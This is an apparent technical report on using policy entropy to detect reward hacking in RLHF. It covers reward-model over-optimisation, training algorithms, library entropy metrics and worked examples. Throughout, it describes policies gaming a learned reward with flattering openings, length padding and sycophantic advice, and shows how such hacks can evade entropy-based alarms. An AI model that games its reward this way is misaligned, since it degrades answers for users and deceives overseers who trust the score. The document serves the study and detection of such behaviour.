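# Policy entropy as a warning sign of reward hacking in RLHF

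## Reward hacking in preference training, and why entropy might reveal it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. The score only estimates what people want, so the language model can raise it while its answers get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is hard to notice during training because the score, the number engineers watch most closely, keeps going up.

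Policy entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. It needs no human labels and takes a couple of lines of code to log, so it is an attractive candidate for an early warning sign. Whether it works depends on how reward hacking affects the model's output distribution.

### How preference training works

Training usually starts from a model that already follows instructions. The model being trained is called the policy. For a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as a baseline for comparison.

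The human feedback in RLHF consists of comparisons between answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several chatbots. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. The record does not include a reason, and the preferred answer was more up to date, longer and more cautious. A reward model has to infer from many such pairs which of these properties people care about, and it can get this wrong.

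The standard way to turn comparisons into a score is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each response a number $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A response has a 50% chance of being chosen when the two scores are equal, 73% when it leads by 1, and 95% when it leads by 3. Training the reward model means choosing $r$ to make the observed choices as likely as possible. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, and a score of 4 has meaning only relative to other scores. In practice, the reward model is a language model that outputs a single number instead of predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word).

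The policy then trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the proxy reward, a stand-in for true quality. The second penalises drift from the reference model, measured by the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the policy and reference model assign the same probabilities, and it grows when the policy often produces responses that the reference model rarely would. The weight $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to offset a given amount of drift.

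Four algorithms recur in the experiments. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses and makes tokens more likely when they lead to more reward than a separate "value" network predicted. It also clips each update, so that no single batch can move the policy far. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) drops the value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and judges each against the average reward of the others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) also compares responses within a group, rescales the differences by the group's standard deviation, and keeps PPO's clipping. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has neither a separate reward model nor a sampling step. It trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Let $\ell(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is positive when the policy gives a response more probability than the reference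 model does. DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)\,]\big),$$

so that the policy's own log-probabilities, measured against the reference model's, do the job of the reward.

### When the score rises and quality falls

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimisation that systematically moves probability onto outputs that score highly on the proxy reward but worse on the true objective. This shows during over-optimisation, the stage of training when the proxy reward is still rising but true quality is falling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes over-optimisation from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, but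 that reward doesn't fully match the true objective. Lambert's examples include stock phrases such as "Certainly!", unhelpful answers that are long and confident, and rare tokens repeated because a quirk of the reward model favours them.

Plotting over-optimisation requires many quality judgements throughout training, and human judgements are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and scored the results with both models. Because the gold model's score defines true quality in this setup,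 they could measure quality as often as they liked and plot it against KL divergence.

The gold score rises, peaks and then declines, while the proxy score goes on rising. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the curve is $R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$. Setting the derivative of the reinforcement-learning curve to zero puts its peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, so a modest fall in $b$ moves the peak a long way out. Larger proxies had smaller $b$. The best-of-$n$ formula also passed a real test of prediction: Gao and colleagues settled on it with data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats of KL divergence, and it held when they went on to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. (A nat is the unit of information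 that goes with natural logarithms.)

They also found that adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like early stopping, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for comparable gains, so they advise against comparing KL values across methods. Since KL divergence alone does not show how far over-optimisation has gone, a second measure such as entropy could be useful.

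Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the policy producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found the same hump in DPO and two related methods, which have no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Runs that allowed more drift often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates. Policy size mattered more than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where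 policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In the DPO experiments, the smallest model over-optimised almost at once and the largest was the least prone to it. The two findings may not conflict, since under DPO a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model.

Collecting fresh comparisons reduces over-optimisation up to a point. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the gold-model design over four rounds, each with new comparisons of the latest policy's responses and a newly trained reward model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but for most variants the gains diminished after three rounds, and every design still showed a little over-optimisation after the fourth.

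The amount of preference data also limits how much drift is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. By this law, with ten times as much data, only about 2.3 more nats of drift are useful. Using $\log M$ alone fitted the results for their smallest proxy nearly as well, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that returns diminish quickly. They tested the law by selecting and reweighting sampled responses, without training a policy, so their results don't directly show how entropy changes during training.

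In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at KL values similar to those that 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models from the same family reached without immediate collapse. This result comes from one training method and one model family, but it suggests that a KL threshold tuned on one model may fail on another.

### Policy entropy and its collapse

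The entropy of a probability distribution is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i .$$

A policy that gives each of four possible answers to a question a probability of 25% has an entropy of $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats. If it moves to 97% on one answer and 1% on each of the others, its entropy drops to 0.17 nats, and at complete certainty it is zero. The entropy is the same whether the policy favors the best of the four answers or the worst.

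A language model generates text one token at a time, sampling each token from a new probability distribution. Policy entropy is usually the average entropy of these distributions over sampled responses. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), a study of training on verifiable rewards (checks such as whether the final answer is correct), uses this definition. There are several ways to estimate policy entropy, and they sometimes give different results.

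Entropy collapse is a fast or sustained fall of policy entropy towards zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes it as a feedback loop. Training reinforces the responses that won, which concentrates the distribution and lowers entropy. The policy then tries fewer alternatives and is less likely to find a better one. In one of the paper's runs, which used a search agent rather than a preference-trained assistant, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring.

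The worry there is lost exploration. Wolf and colleagues mention entropy collapse for the same reason: a policy carried over from one round of RLHF to the next may have too little entropy left for further optimisation to have any effect. But a policy can stop exploring without hacking its reward, so entropy can serve as an alarm for reward hacking only if it is also linked to the hacking itself.

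### The hypothesis

For a fall in entropy to warn of reward hacking in particular, three things have to hold.

1. **Exploits are narrow.** The responses that earn undeserved reward occupy a small region of the space of possible outputs.
2. **Hacking concentrates the policy.** A policy that finds such a region moves much of its probability there.
3. **Honest improvement concentrates the policy less.** A policy that is really getting better keeps more of its spread.

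Monitoring entropy can miss reward hacking if the exploits work across a wide range of responses, or if the policy doesn't settle on a few of them, because entropy may then stay level. It can also give false alarms. If real improvement narrows the policy as much as hacking does, entropy falls in every run, including those without hacking.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) analyses a reward that involves no human preferences. The policy samples several answers to a question, and an answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that training on this reward drives the probability of the policy's initially most likely answer to 1, which reduces entropy to zero. This is a clear case of reward hacking when that answer is wrong, but entropy also falls to zero when the answer is correct. The proof therefore supports the claim that hacking concentrates the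 policy, but it is also a counterexample to the claim that honest improvement concentrates it less.

*Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on task outcomes, treats some decline in entropy as healthy, since a policy should become more confident in behaviour that works. It declares a collapse only when a sustained fall in entropy coincides with a plateau in reward. This rule is sensible where the reward tracks success, but it does not carry over to RLHF as it stands. The proxy reward is still rising during over-optimisation, so the rule would not trigger at that stage.

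*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) contains an early proposal to use entropy in preference training itself. They trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, and tracked entropy over the ten most probable next tokens. In their account, rising entropy is harmless, but a switch from rising to falling is a strong sign that the win rate, as judged by a reward model, is about to drop. This is encouraging, but their measure covers only the top ten tokens. Their second warning sign is a fall in the total probability of those tokens, which makes outputs more random. The two signs can move the entropy of the full distribution in opposite directions, so monitoring ordinary policy entropy might miss what their narrower measure detects.

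### Two hacks with different effects on entropy

Suppose annotators tend to favour answers that agree with them, and the reward model has learned this preference. Wang and colleagues describe the crudest way to exploit it, in which the policy inserts phrases such as "you're right that", whatever the user has said. If training settles on one flattering opening for every prompt, the tokens of that opening become almost certain and their entropy falls to nearly zero. The exploit is narrow and the policy concentrates on it, as the hypothesis requires. But ordinary variation between batches could hide the drop in average entropy. In a response of 200 tokens with an average entropy of 0.50 nats per token, a fixed opening of ten tokens lowers the average only to about 0.475 if the entropy of the other tokens doesn't change.

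Policies readily exploit a reward model that has learned to favour length. Wang and colleagues cite work by Singhal and colleagues in which responses grew steadily longer over training, through restatements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. A policy can pad an answer in countless ways, such as adding a different caveat, anecdote or closing summary each time, and all of them earn the extra reward. Because the reward doesn't push the policy towards any particular filler, entropy per token can hold steady, or even rise if the filler is less predictable than the substance around it. Entropy summed over the whole response will tend to rise because there are more tokens. Padding that repeats earlier sentences word for word would lower per-token entropy, since copied text is easy to predict. The same flaw in the reward model can therefore push entropy either way, depending on which form of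 padding the policy finds first.

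## How policy entropy is measured during training

The padding example used two entropies, one per token and one for the whole response, which could move in different directions. Training libraries log both, sometimes under similar names, and don't all estimate them the same way. A falling curve is hard to interpret without knowing which entropy it shows.

### Token entropy and response entropy

Let $y_{<t}$ be the tokens written before position $t$, and $V$ the policy's vocabulary. The entropy of the next-token distribution at position $t$ is

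$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and its average over sampled responses is the policy entropy. The exact calculation uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary, at every position. A cheaper estimate uses only the tokens that the policy actually drew:

$$\hat{H} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $T$ is the length of the response. Policy-gradient training computes these log-probabilities anyway, so the estimate costs almost nothing. Entropy is by definition the average of $-\ln \pi(v)$ over draws from $\pi$, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) accordingly writes policy entropy in both forms. They agree on average only if the tokens come from the same distribution that supplies the log-probabilities.

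The entropy of whole responses is

$$H(\pi; x) = -\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \ln \pi(y \mid x).$$

This sum runs over every possible response, so nobody can calculate it directly, but it splits into token entropies. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\ln \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Now take the negative average over responses. At each position, averaging over the next token with the earlier ones held fixed gives $H_t$. Therefore

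$$H(\pi; x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t\right].$$

Each extra token adds to a response's total entropy, so length distorts this measure. A policy that writes 200 tokens at an average of 0.50 nats per token has a response entropy of 100 nats. If it shifts to 400 tokens at 0.40 nats per token, its entropy per token falls by a fifth, but its response entropy rises to 160 nats.

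Dividing by length removes its direct effect, but the per-token average can still correlate with length. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) had a model score reasoning responses and found that tokens near the end had higher log-probabilities than tokens near the start, so longer responses looked more predictable per token. *PEAR* (2025) found the opposite when reasoning models answered mathematics problems, with longer responses associated with higher average entropy across all the model families it examined. The first result compares positions within responses, the second compares models and benchmarks, and neither involves preference training. They are still a good reason to plot response length next to entropy.

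### A worked example

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia and the policy writes "It is Canberra". For simplicity, we treat each word as one token and ignore the end-of-response marker.

| Position | Next-token distribution | Token drawn | Exact entropy | Minus log-probability of the token drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It 50%, The 30%, Canberra 20% | It | 1.030 | 0.693 |
| 2 | is 90%, was 10% | is | 0.325 | 0.105 |
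| 3 | Canberra 98%, Sydney 2% | Canberra | 0.098 | 0.020 |
| Mean | | | 0.484 | 0.273 |

The first entry in the exact column is $-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) = 1.030$. The sampled estimate for that entry is just $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$. If the policy had drawn "Sydney" at the last position, that token would have added $-\ln 0.02 = 3.912$ to the sum, and the sampled mean would have been 1.57 instead of 0.27. The exact mean would still have been 0.484, because the three distributions would not have changed.

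Averaged over many draws, the sampled estimate converges to the exact entropy. At the third position, its expected value is $0.98 \times 0.020 + 0.02 \times 3.912 = 0.098$. But individual draws vary widely, especially when the policy is nearly deterministic, because almost every token contributes close to zero and a rare one contributes a lot. The sampled estimate is therefore noisiest, relative to its size, when entropy is already close to collapse.

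### Settings that change the number

The logged value can shift while the model's weights stay exactly as they were.

Sampling temperature is the most direct cause. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) calculates entropy after this rescaling. At the second position in the table, a temperature of 0.7 turns 90% and 10% into about 96% and 4%, and the entropy drops from 0.33 to 0.17. Drawing tokens at 0.7 but averaging their negative log-probabilities at temperature 1 gives 0.20, which is not the entropy of either distribution.

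Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches $p$, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With $p = 0.95$, the first two distributions in the table are unchanged, but the third loses "Sydney" and its entropy becomes zero. Mean entropy over the response falls from 0.48 to 0.45. Truncation removes rare tokens, so it reduces entropy by the largest proportion in policies that are already confident.

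The reported entropy depends on how token entropies are averaged. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages within each response first and then across responses. The source code of verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, pools all the tokens in a batch by default, but also offers per-response means and sums. For a batch of two responses, one with 10 tokens at 1.0 nats each and one with 90 tokens at 0.2, the pooled average is 0.28, the average of the response means is 0.60, and the average of the response sums is 14. If the second response grows to 190 tokens at the same entropy per token, the pooled average falls to 0.24, the average of means stays at 0.60, and the average of sums rises to 24. A policy that learns to pad its longer answers could therefore lower the pooled average without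 becoming more certain about any token.

Masks determine which tokens are included in the average entropy. Including the prompt, or text returned by a search engine or other tool, mixes in the policy's uncertainty about text it did not write. PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, TorchRL, can build the policy's distributions over response tokens only, over the assistant's turns in a longer conversation, or over all valid tokens. Some trainers can also drop responses that hit the length limit, which makes length hacking harder to detect because the dropped responses are the ones with the most padding.

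Measured entropy also depends on the prompts. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* measures entropy on batches drawn at random from the training prompts. A batch with many factual questions will tend to have lower entropy than one with many story requests. A fixed set of probe prompts avoids this variation but misses exploits that appear only on other prompts.

The policy has to write new responses to the probe prompts each time entropy is measured. Suppose the starting model chose between two answers with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and training moves the policy to 99% and 1%. On new responses, entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.06. On responses saved from the starting model, the mean negative log-probability is a cross-entropy, and it rises from 0.33 to 0.47 because a tenth of those responses contain an answer to which the policy now gives only a 1% probability. An alarm set to detect falling entropy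 would therefore miss this collapse if it used the saved responses.

### What training libraries log

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for PPO in the TRL library, lists two entropies. The first, `objective/entropy`, sums the negative log-probabilities of the sampled tokens in each response, then averages over responses. It estimates the entropy of whole responses, so it grows with their length. The second, `policy/entropy_avg`, is computed from the full next-token distributions during the updates that follow. The documentation warns that the two can diverge because the policy changes while the second accumulates, but summing rather than averaging over tokens usually makes a much larger difference. On the "Canberra" response, the first method gives 0.82 and the second, before any update, gives 0.48. An older page, Hugging Face's *PPOv2 Trainer*, described `objective/entropy`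 as "the mean entropy of the policy", which could lead readers to mistake a sum over tokens for a per-token average.

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* defines the `entropy` metric in TRL's GRPO trainer as the average entropy of the token predictions in the generated responses, excluding truncated responses if the user has chosen to mask them. The trainer logs KL divergence from the reference model only when the KL penalty is on, and it is off by default.

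NeMo RL, NVIDIA's library, uses a sampled estimate with a correction. Many systems generate text with one program and train with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* gives the formula as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{inference}}}\left[-\frac{\pi_{\text{training}}}{\pi_{\text{inference}}} \ln \pi_{\text{training}}\right].$$

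The ratio reweights tokens drawn by the generating program so that the average reflects the model in the training program. NVIDIA uses this metric to watch for entropy collapse, but calls the estimate fairly rough and recommends against using it for an entropy bonus, a term that rewards the policy for higher entropy.

verl does not record policy entropy by default. Its *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language reference to its settings and metrics, explains that `actor/entropy` appears only if the user turns on the calculation or sets a nonzero entropy bonus. The metrics for drift from the reference model are also off by default. verl still records `actor/ppo_kl`, but this metric compares the policy with a recent version of itself and can stay small throughout a run that ends up far from the starting model. By default, verl samples at temperature 1 without top-p truncation, so the sampled and exact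 entropies describe the same distribution.

### How entropy relates to KL divergence

KL divergence is an average difference between two log-probabilities, the policy's and the reference model's. Reversing the sign and separating the two terms gives

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\ln \pi(y \mid x)]}_{H(\pi;\,x)} + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)].$$

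The first term is the policy's entropy, and the second is the average log-probability that the reference model assigns to the policy's responses. A KL penalty of weight $\beta$ therefore already includes an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$ and a reward for responses that are likely under the reference model. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) interprets its penalty this way, with a teacher model in place of the reference model.

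The table below applies the identity to a question with two possible answers. The reference model gives them 90% and 10%.

| Policy | Entropy | Average log-probability under the reference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% (unchanged) | 0.325 | −0.325 | 0 |
| 100% / 0% | 0 | −0.105 | 0.105 |
| 74% / 26% | 0.573 | −0.677 | 0.104 |
| 10% / 90% | 0.325 | −2.083 | 1.758 |

The second and third policies have almost the same KL divergence, but their entropy differs because one has collapsed onto a single answer and the other has spread out. The last policy now favors the answer that was unlikely under the reference model. Its entropy is exactly what it was at the start, so only KL divergence shows the change. In RLHF, a policy could similarly replace one narrow habit with another, such as a fixed polite opening with a fixed flattering one, without any net fall in entropy.

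The middle column shows the average log-probability under the reference model, which helps distinguish two cases that entropy alone cannot. This average rises when the policy becomes more certain of answers the reference model already favoured, as in the second row, and falls when the policy concentrates on something the reference model rarely wrote.

All these quantities can come from the same samples, as *Policy Split* (2026) shows for entropy and KL divergence. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, note that exact KL divergence over whole responses is intractable, so libraries estimate it from sampled tokens. With $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for a sampled token, the two common estimators are

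$$\text{K1} = -\ln r, \qquad \text{K3} = r - 1 - \ln r.$$

K1 and K3 are both correct on average, and K3 has the lower variance. With K1, the identity holds for every sampled token, so adding the logged KL divergence to the sampled mean of $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives the mean of $\ln \pi$. The sampled entropy is the negative of that mean. With K3, the identity holds only on average, so the sums for a single batch will not match exactly. Either way, entropy and KL divergence must both be sums over tokens or both be averages.

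### Different words and different meanings

Token entropy measures uncertainty about wording. A policy can be unsure how to phrase an answer and completely fixed on what the answer is, so researchers who care about variety of content use other measures on several responses to the same prompt. The share of distinct $n$-grams counts how many of the word sequences of length $n$ in those responses are different. Embedding distance converts each response to a vector and averages the distances between them. Semantic entropy groups responses that mean the same thing and calculates

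$$H_{\text{sem}}(x) = -\sum_{i} P(C_i \mid x) \ln P(C_i \mid x),$$

where $P(C_i \mid x)$ is the probability of the $i$-th group of meanings.

*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) estimates this from samples, following a method by Farquhar and colleagues. It uses the mean log-probability per token instead of the sum so that longer responses don't have a disproportionate effect on the result. For questions with a short final answer, a simpler version is the entropy over extracted answers, which ignores the rest of the response. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes this answer entropy from the averaged token entropy it logs.

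Suppose a user asks whether to accept a job offer. A policy has two fixed replies, one for accepting and one against, and gives each half the time. After further training, it always says to accept, but in eight equally likely phrasings. The figures below assume that every reply is four tokens long.

| | Two fixed replies, for and against | Eight ways of saying "accept" |
|---|---|---|
| Response entropy | ln 2 = 0.69 | ln 8 = 2.08 |
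| Entropy per token | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.69 | 0 |

Token entropy has tripled, while the advice has narrowed to one option. If annotators tend to reward encouragement, a hack might look just like this, and an alarm on falling policy entropy would not go off. Distinct $n$-grams would probably rise too, because they also depend on wording.

High token entropy doesn't guarantee meaningful output. In reasoning experiments with strong entropy regularisation, *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that average token entropy rose substantially while the outputs degenerated into largely meaningless sequences. Semantic entropy takes more computation to monitor during training, because it needs several responses per prompt and a way of judging whether two of them mean the same thing. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy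 for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses semantic entropy to order the training questions from easy to hard, and token entropy to find the positions at risk of collapse.

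## Theory: what optimising a learned reward does to entropy

For a fixed prompt, the reference model, the reward scores and the KL weight $\beta$ determine the distribution that maximises the RLHF objective, and therefore its entropy. Real training only approaches this optimum and may stop well short of it, so results about single training steps matter too.

### The optimal policy and its entropy

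Writing out the KL divergence as an average turns the objective for one prompt into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\ln \pi(y) - \ln\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)\Big].$$

The product $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ gives every response a weight. The weights don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, produces a probability distribution:

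$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective equals $-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta \ln Z$. Training cannot change $Z$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) give this proof in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and use it to examine how diverse the optimum is. The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior. An earlier paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued for that reading on the grounds that maximising reward alone makes the distribution collapse.

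A smaller weight $\beta$ makes the optimum more sensitive to differences in reward. If one response scores 1 point more than another, the optimum multiplies its relative probability by $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ at $\beta = 1$, and by $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ at $\beta = 0.1$.

Taking the logarithm of $\pi^*$ and averaging gives its entropy:

$$H(\pi^*) = \ln Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}].$$

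Differentiating with respect to $\lambda = 1/\beta$ shows more clearly what happens as the penalty weakens:

$$\frac{dH}{d\lambda} = -\,\text{Cov}_{\pi^*}(\ln \pi_{\text{ref}},\, r) \;-\; \lambda\,\text{Var}_{\pi^*}(r).$$

The covariance is positive when responses that are likely under the reference model tend to score higher, and negative when they tend to score lower. The variance is never negative, so the last term can never raise entropy. A weaker penalty can therefore raise entropy only if the covariance is negative enough to outweigh that term.

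### Two worked examples

Suppose the reference model gives each of four answers a probability of 25%, and the reward model scores one of them 1 and the others 0. At $\beta = 0.5$ the favoured answer has a weight of $e^2 = 7.39$, against 1 for each of the others. Its probability rises to $7.39/10.39 = 71\%$, the others fall to 9.6% each, and entropy drops from 1.39 to 0.92 nats. At $\beta = 0.25$ the favoured answer reaches 95% and entropy is 0.26 nats. These numbers are the same whether the favoured answer is the best of the four or an exploit that the reward model overrates.

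Few reference models spread their probability so evenly. Suppose instead that the reference gives 70% to its usual answer and 10% to each of three others. Suppose also that the reward of 1 goes to one of those three, a flattering reply that would leave users worse off.

| $\beta$ | Usual answer | Exploit | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 10% | 0.94 | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 23% | 1.07 | 0.07 |
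| 0.66 | 52% | 34% | 1.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 43% | 45% | 1.06 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 94% | 0.26 | 1.96 |

Entropy rises before it falls because the policy first has to move probability away from its dominant answer. When the exploit becomes more likely than that answer, at a $\beta$ of about 0.51, entropy is still 1.07. It falls below its starting value only once the exploit makes up 61% of responses.

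The table also describes an idealised training run with natural policy gradient. Each update adds to an answer's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) an amount proportional to the answer's advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the policy's average. With exact advantages and no KL penalty, a policy that starts at the reference model follows the path of distributions in the table, with $1/\beta$ equal to the sum of the step sizes so far. In this run, an alarm set to go off when entropy falls below its starting level would do so only after three in five responses were hacks.

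If the reward instead goes to the usual answer, and that answer is correct, its probability rises from 70% to 95% at $\beta = 0.5$ and entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.27 nats. With the same reference model, reward size and KL weight, honest improvement lowers entropy by 0.67 nats, while the hack raises it by 0.12. KL divergence is higher for the hack (0.41 against 0.19), but only because the exploit was rarer under the reference model. If the correct answer had been the rare one, KL divergence would have been higher for the honest improvement.

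How long the initial rise lasts depends on how varied the exploit is. Let $q$ be the share of responses that contain the exploit, $H_E$ the entropy among those responses, and $H_O$ the entropy among all the others. If training changes only $q$, the total is

$$H = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q) + q\,H_E + (1-q)\,H_O,$$

which peaks at $q = 1/(1 + e^{H_O - H_E})$. In the table, $H_E$ is zero and $H_O$ is 0.68, so the peak comes at 34%. The fixed flattering opening from the earlier example, ten tokens long in a response with 100 nats of entropy, removes about 5 nats. The peak then comes at 0.7%, and entropy falls almost from the start. For padding that makes responses 5 nats more varied than the ones they replace, entropy keeps rising until 99.3% of responses contain it. A long misleading rise like the one in the table therefore needs an exploit that removes little variety, such as a one-word choice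 to agree with the user.

### How a single update changes entropy

These examples assume that every update uses exact advantages for all four answers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived what one update does to entropy under ordinary policy gradient:

$$H(\pi_{k+1}\mid s) - H(\pi_k\mid s) \;\approx\; -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi_k(\cdot\mid s)}\Big(\ln \pi_k(a\mid s),\;\; \pi_k(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\Big).$$

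Here $s$ is the state (the prompt and the tokens written so far) and $a$ is an action (a possible next token). $\pi_k$ is the policy after $k$ updates, $H(\pi_k \mid s)$ is the entropy of its next-token distribution in state $s$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $A(s,a)$ is the advantage of choosing $a$ in $s$. The covariance is over actions sampled from $\pi_k$. For natural policy gradient, the factor $\pi_k(a\mid s)$ drops out and the change in entropy is $-\eta\,\text{Cov}(\ln\pi_k, A)$.

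The proof starts from the change in a softmax policy's entropy, which is approximately minus the covariance between an action's log-probability and the change in its logit. Policy gradient changes each logit by $\eta\,\pi_k(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)$, and substituting this into the covariance gives the result. Reinforcing actions that the policy already prefers therefore lowers entropy, and reinforcing rare ones raises it.

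The second example shows the formula at work. At the reference model, the average reward is 0.1, so the exploit has an advantage of 0.9 and the other three answers have $-0.1$ each. Advantages average to zero, so the covariance in the natural-gradient version is just the average product:

$$0.7(-0.357)(-0.1) + 0.1(-2.303)(0.9) + 0.2(-2.303)(-0.1) = -0.136.$$

A step with $\eta = 0.1$ therefore raises entropy by about 0.014 nats. If the usual answer is rewarded instead, the covariance is $+0.409$ and the same step lowers entropy by 0.041 nats, about three times as much. In the example with a uniform reference, all four log-probabilities are equal, so the covariance starts at zero and entropy begins to fall only once the favoured answer has become more probable than the others.

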